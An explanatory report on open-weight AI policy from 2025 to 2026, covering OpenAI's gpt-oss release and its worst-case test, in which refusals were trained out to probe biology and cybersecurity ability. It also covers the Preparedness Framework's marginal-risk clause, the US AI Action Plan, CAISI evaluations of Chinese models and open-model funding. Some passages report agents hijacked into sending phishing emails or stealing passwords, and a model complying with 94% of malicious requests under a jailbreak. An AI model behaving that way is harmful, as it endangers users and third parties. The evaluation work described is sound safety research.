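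The team first continued the model's reinforcement learning with a reward for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to almost zero without damaging its general abilities. The team then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, using specialist questions and a web browser, and another in cybersecurity, using 264 challenges from hacking competitions. OpenAI kept both versions private.

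The team judged the results against OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, and sets two thresholds in each area, High and Critical. A model reaches the High threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere. Any model that reaches High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases it.

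Nobody can safely test whether a novice would succeed in making a weapon, so Wallace and colleagues mostly used harmless substitute tasks. These included finding mistakes in laboratory procedures and answering questions that normally require practical experience. For one test, scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 procedures from their own work that were not available online and added errors for the models to diagnose. Wallace and colleagues mainly compared the results with those of o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High.

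In biology, the retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the others. It answered written questions well but remained below the expert standard at finding errors in laboratory work. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, collaborated on four more tests, on which the model did about as well as o3 on average.

The training made much less difference in cybersecurity. The original model had not refused any of these tasks, so removing refusals did not help, and web searches rarely did. The retrained version scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level hacking challenges, where a model passes if any of 12 attempts succeeds. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but would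 risk discovery on a live system. No model completed any of five simulated attacks on a whole network without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach, that a little more training in hacking did not fix.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed these results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area even after retraining. The margin in biology may have been narrow. The retrained model was close to o3, and in July OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT agent, a newer closed product, as High in biology.

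The study also cast doubt on one of OpenAI's safeguards. The company had filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data and cut several other biology datasets by about half. To test whether the cut mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had been trained on the full datasets, and found no clear difference in biological ability. They found this somewhat reassuring because it may also mean that an attacker would gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology.

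### The outside reviewers and the limits of the study

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its methods. The reviewers received a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and had an hour to question the paper's authors. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent. As a result, it trained the model on more examples of faulty laboratory procedures and added a new test that could not have appeared in the model's training data.

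OpenAI published the three urgent recommendations from reviewers that it rejected. One was that, in every test, OpenAI should let the model try several times and pick its best attempt. OpenAI replied that it had done this in part and expected little gain from doing more. The reviewers assessed how OpenAI tested the model, but OpenAI decided whether to release it.

The study may understate the risk of gpt-oss because OpenAI used fairly small sets of specialist data and simple software for connecting the model to tools. Attackers may find better versions of both. OpenAI says in its framework that any single round of testing gives a lower bound on what a model can do, because methods of drawing out abilities keep improving. This matters more for open weights because nobody can recall them after release.

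Another limitation, by contrast, makes the additional risk from gpt-oss look larger than it was. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open models, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with them.

### How rivals' models entered the decision

OpenAI also assessed marginal risk, which is whether gpt-oss would add to the risk from models people could already download. Wallace and colleagues write that they emphasized this more than in OpenAI's earlier releases because the company could do so little after publishing the weights.

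At first OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's updated R1. On SecureBio's tests, the retrained gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher than that model with a web browser. During this work, Moonshot released Kimi K2 and Alibaba released Qwen3 Thinking, and OpenAI added both to its own biology tests. On most of these tests, at least one existing open model now scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. But gpt-oss was still clearly ahead of all three on the new laboratory test. OpenAI concluded that Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking were already capable enough that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly raise the biological ability of open models.

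The same comparison would have been less favourable a few weeks earlier, before two Chinese releases reduced the marginal risk of gpt-oss. Those releases were probably not decisive, because gpt-oss had also stayed below the High threshold, which does not depend on what rivals publish. But they made it easier to justify releasing gpt-oss, and OpenAI says the findings contributed to its decision.

Wallace and colleagues warned that, under this reasoning, a series of open releases, none of them a clear leap, could gradually bring open models to High or Critical. They said developers should therefore consider absolute risk as well. They also thought even small open models could reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

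OpenAI could hardly publish such a model under its ordinary rules. The framework describes three main ways to protect a High model from malicious users: making the model reliably refuse to help, monitoring its use, and limiting access to trusted people. None of these works once the weights are public. OpenAI would need a new kind of safeguard, such as a model that resists retraining, or it would have to lower its requirements.

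### The clause on rivals with weaker safeguards

The framework contains a provision for lowering them. OpenAI announced the current version on April 15, 2025, two weeks after Altman had promised an open-weight model. Under a section titled "Marginal risk", OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and three conditions apply:

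- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge that it is making the change.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim.

OpenAI argued that a dangerous system from a careless developer raises the risk for everyone, whatever OpenAI does. Its own safeguards then prevent less harm, it said, because malicious users can turn to the other system, but the safeguards still inconvenience legitimate users. OpenAI presented the third condition as a way to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

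The clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI (Fortune, 2025). The obvious objection is that it makes OpenAI's precautions depend on its least careful competitor. The third condition offers little protection against this, because if a rival published the weights of a High model with no safeguards, almost anything OpenAI did would be more protective. The real constraint is then the condition on overall risk, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition. That judgment is also open to the problem of accumulating risk that Wallace and colleagues described.

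The online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized the framework more broadly. It found the new version clearer than the old one but "not much of a commitment" in substance, because the framework does not specify how certain OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

This matters for the clause because a company with loosely defined requirements can relax them without formally lowering them. The framework also lets the Safety Advisory Group consider the risk from other developers' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The clause's three conditions do not apply to that step.

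In the clause's favour, it obliges OpenAI to announce a change that it might otherwise make quietly. A rival also cannot trigger it merely by selling a better or cheaper model. OpenAI did not need the clause for gpt-oss, which it had judged to be below High capability. But the clause could matter for a later open model if a rival had already published High-capability weights. OpenAI could then argue that publishing its own, with somewhat better safeguards, would add little risk.

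The clause still appears to be in force, although OpenAI has said it will revise the Preparedness Framework. When it published a separate document on its legal obligations in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August it announced changes after a security incident involving Hugging Face and early signs that its forthcoming model Astra might reach Critical in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the changes as a rewrite of the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out stricter monitoring and security during training but does not mention the clause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework on September 1, when the company confirmed that Astra had reached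 Critical.

### What OpenAI has opened since

OpenAI released its next open-weight language models, the two gpt-oss-safeguard models, on October 29, 2025. It made them by fine-tuning the two gpt-oss models to classify content. The operator of a website or chatbot writes its own rules, for example on what counts as harassment, and gives them to the model together with a message. The model classifies the message under those rules and shows its reasoning. The operator can change the rules without retraining the model. OpenAI again used the Apache 2.0 licence.

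These models help companies that have to build many of their own protections when they use open weights, a problem OpenAI pointed out when it released gpt-oss. They do not stop an attacker who runs a private copy of gpt-oss, because the attacker has no reason to install a filter.

OpenAI's strongest models have remained closed. Its list of releases from July to early November 2026 includes GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and several smaller language models, none of them described as open-weight. In August 2026, OpenAI published speed tests of Jalapeño, a chip it had designed for running AI models, in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*. The tests included gpt-oss-120b, by then a year old, which suggests that OpenAI had no newer open model of that kind to test.

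## Open models in the US AI Action Plan of July 2025

On July 23, 2025, thirteen days before OpenAI published gpt-oss, the White House released *America's AI Action Plan*. The 23-page plan endorses open-weight models and lists ways for federal agencies to support them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, attributes it to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP); David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. President Trump had ordered the plan on January 23, three days after DeepSeek published R1.

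### The public consultation

OSTP requested public comments from February 6 to March 15. According to the law firm Mintz (2025), the request included open-source development as a topic of interest. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka's *The People Have Spoken* (2025) studied the 10,068 responses that the White House published. They read 45 closely and used one of Google's language models to classify the full set. Only 16 responses came from large technology companies, which disagreed about open weights.

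Meta asked for the most. It wanted federal agencies to use open models, the government to promote their export, and no export controls on their weights. It wrote that such controls would allow "Chinese companies like DeepSeek to set the AI standard", as quoted in Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. Meta had made almost the same argument before R1 existed, without naming a company. It told NTIA in March 2024 that restricting open models would let other countries take the lead, according to The Decoder.

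In its submission of March 13, OpenAI (2025) called open versus closed source "a false choice" and wrote that the United States needed both. It argued that supplying open models to friendly countries would encourage developers there to build on American technology. OpenAI did not ask for funding for open models or promise to publish one, although Altman promised one 18 days later.

OpenAI named DeepSeek eight times, mostly as a security threat or as proof that the American lead was shrinking. It described DeepSeek as "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available" and warned that the Chinese government could force the company to manipulate its models. But it used DeepSeek mainly to support other requests, such as relief from state AI laws and permission to train on copyrighted works.

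Anthropic also raised concerns about R1, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek*. The company recommended tighter controls on chips and export restrictions on "certain model weights". Carvão and colleagues interpret this as opposition to openness, but restrictions on exporting some weights need not cover published ones, which the Biden administration's export rule had exempted. Their evidence that Amazon also opposed openness is weaker, because the passage they quote is about using AI for cyber defence.

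The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted the government to punish people who use AI to cause harm, and not to impose rules "based on speculative fear" on developers. The passages that Carvão and colleagues quote do not address open weights directly, but the firm's principle, applied consistently, would leave developers free to publish them, because the case for stopping a release usually rests on harm that has not happened yet.

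Many smaller players supported open models outright. The internet company Cloudflare asked the government to let open models be transferred freely worldwide. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI, wanted agencies to favour them. CDT (2025), the civil-liberties group that had criticized Senator Hawley's bill, and the think tank IFP (2025) also asked the government to support open AI. IBM argued that open weights would improve safety by helping researchers develop protections such as "self-destructing models", which become useless if someone retrains them for a harmful purpose.

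### The case for open models in the plan

AGORA's online archive of AI policy documents reproduces the plan in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The White House first gave familiar reasons for supporting open models: startups' independence from closed providers, data privacy and academic research.

The White House also made a geopolitical argument, writing that open models could become global standards in some areas of business and research and that "for that reason, they also have geostrategic value". It wanted America to have leading open models "founded on American values". This argument depends on it being hard to switch models. Programmers abroad who have built their products around one family of models are likely to stay with it, and their products also inherit the models' behavior, including refusals to discuss certain topics.

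The passage does not mention China, but Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, wrote in the center's *Noteworthy* (2025) that Chinese open-weight models were beating American ones in capability and usage. He argued that correcting this should be the current priority.

Releasing open weights is a weak way to gain influence, however. A foreign company that builds on an American open model can retrain it to reflect other values, and Chinese laboratories had used Llama to catch up with American ones. Some members of the administration shared this concern, according to Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025), which called the plan's support for open models unexpected.

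The White House also wrote that whether and how to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer", which protected companies whether they wanted to publish their models or hold them back. A developer that withheld its weights for safety reasons would lose nothing under the plan, though it might lose some goodwill in Washington. The passage on open models did not discuss misuse or set any test that a model should pass before publication.

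### The five actions on open models

The White House listed five actions to create what it called a supportive environment.

Anyone who wants large amounts of computing power usually has to sign a long contract with a big cloud company, which most academics and many startups cannot afford. The White House wanted to develop spot and forward markets for computing, like those for oil or grain. A startup could then buy a few weeks of chip time at the current price, or fix the price of chip time it will need next year. DeepSeek-V3's final training run used 2,048 chips for about two months, and these markets might make that much chip time easier to buy. Training at the frontier would still be out of reach, since Anthropic told OSTP that by 2027 a single frontier model would need clusters drawing about five gigawatts.

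The White House asked for partnerships with technology companies to expand the resources available through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives academics access to computing, data and models. The National Science Foundation (NSF) had been running NAIRR as a pilot since January 2024.

The Action Plan also called for the foundations of a "lean and sustainable" organisation for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) that could connect more researchers and teachers to AI resources. It did not specify how large that organisation should be or who would pay for it.

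OSTP was to publish a new National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan to guide federal research spending. Elsewhere in the Action Plan, the White House asked for this strategy to prioritize understanding how models work and keeping them under control. It did not ask for a share of the money to go to open models.

Under the plan, NTIA was to bring together interested parties and encourage small and medium-sized businesses to use open models. The White House did not limit this to American models, and a small company looking for a free model in July 2025 might well have chosen a Chinese one.

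None of the five actions would pay a company or laboratory to train an open model. Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote the Allen Institute for AI's response to the consultation, referred to the plan's "limited comments on open models" in Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*. In August 2025, the NSF joined Nvidia in funding the Allen Institute to build open models, but none of the five actions had called for this.

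### Testing for security risks

The White House gave most of the plan's testing work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration created the center as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it under the new name in June 2025.

CAISI was to work with developers to test frontier models for national-security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A company could decline and still publish its weights. Anthropic welcomed the plan's stronger safety testing but said the country still needed transparency standards and strict export controls. The safety pact President Trump announced in September 2026 was also voluntary, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*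 (2026).

CAISI could study many Chinese models without their developers' cooperation because they were open to download. The White House asked it to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points or censor their answers, and to publish the results where appropriate. It also asked CAISI to assess the models' capabilities, their adoption abroad and any security flaws. OpenAI had proposed in March that the government check foreign models for back doors and malign influence.

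### The evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025

CAISI published its first evaluation under the plan on September 30, 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models (the original R1, an update from May and the newer V3.1) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The 19 benchmarks included public tests and private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results:

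- The best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.
- One American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance on 13 benchmarks.
- Agents are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. In the simulation, some sent phishing emails or stole passwords.
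- With a common trick for getting around refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests. The American models complied with 8%.
- The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives.

Secretary Lutnick concluded that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The results on hijacked agents do support a warning to businesses, since giving such an agent access to company email is a real risk.

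The refusal results are less informative about open weights, because users who run a model themselves can get around its safeguards, as NIST (2026) acknowledged when CAISI assessed a later Chinese model.

Despite the poor results, downloads of DeepSeek's models from sharing sites had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, and NIST credited R1 with driving the adoption of Chinese models generally.

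### Later evaluations and the eight-month lag

In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. It was the most capable Chinese model at its release, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. DeepSeek V4 Pro became the most capable Chinese model in April 2026. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) puts it about eight months behind the American frontier.

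To get a figure in months, CAISI borrowed a method that examiners use to compare students who have answered different questions. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to five subject areas. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI then rescaled the abilities so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

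| Test | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another language | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
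| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 46% | not available | 63% | 79% |

The lag depends heavily on which tests are used. On the benchmarks DeepSeek picked for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models only two months older. It did much worse on PortBench and part of ARC-AGI-2, whose tasks are not public, so developers can't easily prepare for them. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, which makes its estimate more credible than DeepSeek's.

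CAISI's finding on cost had also changed. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American competitor in price and ability, on five of seven benchmarks. Across all seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI deserves credit for publishing a result that helped DeepSeek, since Secretary Lutnick had used the first evaluation to promote American AI.

The next leading open model, GLM-5.2, was closer to the frontier. Z.ai, another Chinese company, released it in June 2026. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was similar overall to GPT-5.2, then six months old, and matched Opus 4.6, then four months old, in cybersecurity. A joint test by NIST and the UK's AI Security Institute found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was even stronger in cybersecurity.

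These lags matter for American release decisions because they affect marginal risk. Based on overall ability alone, a company could have released a model as capable as its best from eight months earlier without exceeding V4 Pro. Based on the cybersecurity results, it could have released an even newer model by the summer of 2026. CAISI did not draw this conclusion, and its estimates do not show that releasing such a model would be safe.

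### What agencies had done by late 2026

Kratsios expected agencies to carry out the plan within six to twelve months, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. That period ended in July 2026.

The evaluations of Chinese models are the plan's clearest success. CAISI published the first one ten weeks after the plan, and NIST's list of CAISI publications later included an evaluation of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a model from August 2026. By then NIST was calling the centre CAISSI, probably because President Trump had ordered that AI be renamed "super intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA rushing to obey that order.

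NAIRR also moved forward. Later in 2025 the NSF invited bids to run a permanent operations centre for it, a first step toward the lasting organisation the White House had asked for. The outcome of the other actions is uncertain. OSTP's research strategy was already in preparation when the plan came out, since the White House called it "forthcoming". Success is harder to define for the computing market and the small-business campaign. The White House asked agencies to "accelerate the maturation" of the market and to "help drive adoption", and the second request is broad enough that NTIA could meet it by holding a single meeting.

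IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the plan does not bind federal agencies, unlike three executive orders the president issued with it. Those orders dealt with data centre permits, exports of American AI technology, and political bias in AI that the government buys. None was mainly about open weights. The plan's open-model actions came with no budget, and a larger NAIRR would need money from Congress. Publishing weights was already legal, and the plan did not change that.

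### How much was new

Much of the plan continued earlier policy. The Biden administration had already declined to restrict open weights and had set up the institute that became CAISI. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS traces NAIRR to a 2020 bill and says it has had support from both parties since. In December 2024, a bipartisan House group recommended more computing power for researchers, and House Science Committee staff (2026) listed this among the proposals that matched the plan.

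In 2024 NTIA wanted to monitor the risks of open weights and be ready to restrict them if the evidence required it. A year later the White House treated leading open models as a national goal, asked NTIA to promote them, and named no circumstances in which it would want a developer to withhold weights. Withers thought the plan still left room for future restrictions. CAISI's evaluations also provide part of the monitoring NTIA had proposed, because they track how far open models are behind closed ones. But the administration did not commit to any action if that lag shrank.

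It is hard to say how much of this change R1 caused, because DeepSeek published R1 on the day President Trump took office. Some members of the new administration already favoured open models. Vice President JD Vance had written in March 2024, as a senator, that open source was the solution to political bias in AI. R1 probably did more to make the subject urgent than to change officials' minds.

The plan also cannot have prompted OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss, because OpenAI had promised the release in March. OpenAI had already written about open models and "American rails" in its submission to the consultation, and it used similar language when it released gpt-oss in August.

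## Calls for American open-model programs and what was funded, July 2025 to June 2026

The Action Plan endorsed American open models but did not fund the training of one. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the Olmo models at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), had already launched his "American DeepSeek Project" on July 4, 2025, according to Price (2025), in *Nathan Lambert’s ATOM Project Seeks American Open Source AI Models*. In *The American DeepSeek Project*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he asked for a fully open model at the scale of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 within two years. He estimated the cost at roughly $100 million to $500 million, mostly for computing.

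Lambert set the target by size because he expected better training methods to make a model of V3's size far more capable by 2027. He wanted fully open models that could match the leading models of 2025 by then, and was not asking anyone to give away the best models of 2027.

### The ATOM Project

On August 4, the day before OpenAI published gpt-oss, Lambert relaunched the plan as the ATOM Project, short for American Truly Open Models. The Interconnects essay *Towards American Truly Open Models* recommends "at least one lab" that trains open models on 10,000 or more leading chips, though it also calls for several clusters of that size. The project's website later recommended multiple labs instead. Lambert wanted the first frontier models within 6 to 12 months, and smaller versions for phones and laptops.

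Lambert chose 10,000 chips as the entry point because a laboratory has to run experiments while it trains a large model. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, so 10,000 similar chips could repeat it in about 12 days. The rest of the year would go to trial runs and failures. Lambert opposed dividing the chips among many small projects, since none of them could train a leading model. But he wanted more than one laboratory, in case one failed.

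The essay gives no total cost. At DeepSeek's assumed rate of $2 per chip per hour, renting 10,000 chips would cost about $175 million a year. Renting chips for one laboratory would fit within Lambert's July estimate, but three laboratories would cost over $500 million a year, excluding staff.

The website's prominent signatories include Hugging Face chief executive Clement Delangue, Stanford professors Percy Liang and Christopher Manning, and Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI. Some signatories had a stake in the outcome. Ali Farhadi ran Ai2, an obvious candidate for the funding, and Oleksii Kuchaiev was a research director at Nvidia, which sells chips used to train such models.

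### Why the project wants data and code

Lack of access to a model's training data is a problem for research on reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, the method behind R1. According to Lambert, researchers had done most of this work on Alibaba's Qwen models. If a Qwen model's mathematics score rises after such training, the training may have improved its reasoning or brought out solutions to similar problems in Qwen's original data. Researchers who can't search that data will struggle to tell which.

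The project also calls for training code and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Checkpoints let researchers see when an ability first appears and what data the model had been trained on by then.

Lambert wanted the models to be American for different reasons. He argued in July that nobody could prove a Chinese model would never put vulnerabilities into the code it writes, though he thought it very unlikely that one would do so in the near future. He also doubted that fine-tuning could solve such problems, citing R1-1776, a version of R1 retrained by the search company Perplexity.

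### How Chinese models overtook American ones

Much of the project's urgency came from data on which models people were using. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) extended that data to March 2026. It tracks about 1,500 language models and assigns each to a region by the location of its developer's headquarters. A download is any request to Hugging Face for a model's files, whether a person or a program makes it.

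| Region | Total downloads, March 2025 | Total downloads, March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1,150 million | 11.9 times |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 4.1 times |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 2.5 times |

China's total passed the American total in late July 2025. The exact date is somewhat uncertain because Lambert and Brand changed their method that summer. Up to July 10, they used figures Hugging Face supplied for six large developers, with unusual spikes removed. After that, they used their own daily records of all public models and did not remove spikes.

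Qwen accounts for 942 million of the Chinese downloads, almost twice as many as Meta's Llama. DeepSeek had only 128 million in January 2026.

Lambert and Brand also count derivatives, the variants that users make from a published model. Users who upload a derivative to Hugging Face can label it with its parent model. Lambert and Brand count derivatives that have more than five downloads and a parent on their list, but exclude copies only repackaged to run on a personal computer. In February 2026, 70% of new derivatives were made from Chinese models, up from 10% in November 2023. Another 4% were made from European models, which leaves about a quarter for American ones.

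On OpenRouter, the marketplace that Taboga studied, the Chinese share of open-model traffic rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. These figures cover only the ten most used open models each month. Closed models still handled most of OpenRouter's traffic at that time.

### What downloads fail to measure

Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of all downloads. This is because an automated test that fetches a tiny model every time code changes may add thousands of downloads, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers adds only one. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as everything from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral and three Chinese developers combined.

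Download counts can be a misleading measure of use. In June 2025 DeepSeek's models handled 75.6% of the open-model traffic on OpenRouter, yet DeepSeek did not pass Mistral in total downloads until January 2026. The download figures also exclude other sites, such as ModelScope, which is popular in China. Lambert and Brand reply that all the usage data they could find follows the same trend as downloads. That supports the claim that Chinese models lead, but the size of the lead remains uncertain.

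To compare models of different sizes and ages more fairly, they devised a Relative Adoption Metric:

RAM = a model's downloads t days after release / downloads of the tenth-ranked model in its size class at the same age

Qwen3.5-4B, for instance, had 166,000 downloads after a week. The tenth-ranked model between 1 and 5 billion parameters had about 24,000 at the same age, so Qwen3.5-4B scored about 7. Some American models did very well. gpt-oss-120b scored 19 after a week and 20 after six months, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored 17 after a week. Their size class, from 100 to 250 billion parameters, has few popular models, which makes a high score easier to reach. Even so, developers adopted strong American models quickly when they were available.

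### The grant to Ai2

On August 14, 2025, Ai2 announced $152 million for a project called Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science. The NSF contributed $75 million and Nvidia $77 million, which CPS-VO's *NSF & NVIDIA Partner to Develop Fully Open AI Models* describes as "technology, resources, and expertise". Ai2 is to build fully open models trained on scientific papers and data, for uses such as finding new materials and predicting what proteins do. Ai2 (2025) named Noah Smith of Ai2 and the University of Washington project leader. Research groups at four universities also receive support.

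Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the partnership "puts the Action Plan to work", according to the NSF. The plan is very unlikely to have prompted the award, because the award came only 22 days after the plan and through an existing NSF program for research infrastructure.

The grant provides about $30 million a year for five years. That is roughly a sixth of the cost of renting 10,000 chips for a year at $2 an hour each, so the grant could pay for useful scientific models but not for the kind of laboratory Lambert wanted.

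### Olmo 3 and the departures from Ai2

Ai2 announced its new flagship models in *Olmo 3* on November 20, 2025. It published the weights with the data, code and intermediate stages so that researchers can trace a model back to its training data. On its website, the ATOM Project called Olmo 3 32B Think the best fully open reasoning model. The model has 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many as V3. Lambert recalled in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that Ai2 had hoped to release Olmo 3 by July but used the delay to train a larger model.

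Ai2 then lost many of the people who had built its models. Farhadi's departure became public on March 12, 2026. He joined Microsoft's AI organisation with Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led Olmo and helped lead the NSF project, and Ranjay Krishna, who led Ai2's Molmo models for images and text. GeekWire reported that Ai2's main funder, a $3.1 billion foundation that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen had planned, would favour practical uses of AI over building open foundation models. The foundation said that Ai2's mission had not changed and that it was still developing its own strategy. Ai2's board chair, Bill Hilf, said the board had to consider whether trying to keep up with companies spending billions was the best use of charitable money.

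The NSF project continued. By May 2026 Ai2 was using the computing cluster the grant had paid for, and it reported that a Molmo 2 model with 8 billion parameters beat the original 72-billion version on key tests. Lambert left later in the year. He wrote that fully open methods for the later stages of training were about as far behind as they had ever been. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) presented Ai2's next suite of language models that November. The models range from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and Ai2 built them for researchers with little computing power.

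### Nvidia, Reflection AI and Arcee

Nvidia became the most productive American developer of open models after Meta's Llama 4. It had published a Nemotron model with 340 billion parameters in 2024, before R1, so DeepSeek did not prompt it to start. In 2025 it released Nemotron Nano 9B v2, which the ATOM Project rated equal to or better than Chinese models of that size. By March 2026 it had also released Nemotron 3 Super, with 120 billion parameters. Nvidia publishes much but not all of its training data (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*), so Nemotron falls between open-weight and fully open.

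Reflection AI, a startup, raised $2 billion to build frontier open models, four times the top of Lambert's July estimate. When the ATOM Project listed American developers in November 2025, it gave Reflection's model as "TBD". The list also included Arcee, a smaller startup that was building the Trinity family of models with Datology and Prime Intellect. Like R1, the Trinity models use only some of their parameters for each token. Arcee planned to release them under the Apache 2.0 licence.

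The list also weakens part of the ATOM Project's original argument. In August, Lambert compared Meta to a single runner racing against five Chinese ones. By November, according to the website, about 20 laboratories in each country were releasing good open models, but the American ones had less influence because their models were smaller and their licences more restrictive.

Between August 2025 and late March 2026, Nvidia's models had 30.7 million downloads, Ai2's had 14.8 million and IBM's had 8.6 million. OpenAI, which earns its money from closed models, had 79 million downloads of gpt-oss, more than the other three combined. Qwen's models had 153.6 million downloads in February 2026 alone.

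### Does research need American open models?

American researchers can keep using Chinese weights, which are free and often come with few restrictions, but the supply may not last. In Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control* (March 2026), Lambert discussed recent turmoil at Qwen with the policy writer Dean Ball and said he had long expected a year in which many open-model projects would shut down because they cost too much and were too similar.

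But the main things researchers lack are training data and code, which a fully open model from any country could supply. Lambert himself mentioned Swiss and Emirati projects that were training open models. His argument about hidden vulnerabilities is a better reason for wanting American models, though it applies more to companies that let a model write their software than to universities studying how models learn.

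Researchers also don't always need a model near the frontier. Lambert wrote in his farewell that Olmo had been influential even though it was far behind the best models, including those of its own size. He had visited a leading university where many graduate students were building on it. Wiggers notes that researchers have long used Pythia, a suite of small models from 2023, to study how models memorize text. These examples support funding small, well-documented models, which costs much less than buying clusters of 10,000 chips. Large clusters make more sense for studying agents that work on long tasks, since small models often can't complete them.

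### Does adoption bring influence?

The ATOM Project argues that a country gains "soft power" when people build on its models, but the OpenRouter figures give some reason to doubt this. Meta's share of open-model traffic fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero in August. The Chinese phone maker Xiaomi's share rose from zero to 27.2% by January 2026 with a model it had released in December. If customers switch this easily, a lead in usage gives a country little influence over them.

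Shares of new derivatives change more slowly than shares of usage. Llama and Google's Gemma each kept about 10% of new derivatives through early 2026, although their developers released few models in that time. People who have learned to modify a model and written tools for it seem more reluctant to switch than people who only send it requests. The influence argument is therefore more convincing for research and specialised software than for ordinary use.

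Ball said governments abroad also wanted open models because they feared that an American president might order companies to cut off their access to closed ones. The Defense Department had just designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Ball thought that dispute would deepen the fear. Nobody could enforce such an order against weights that a country had already downloaded, so open models also give Washington less leverage over the countries that adopt them.

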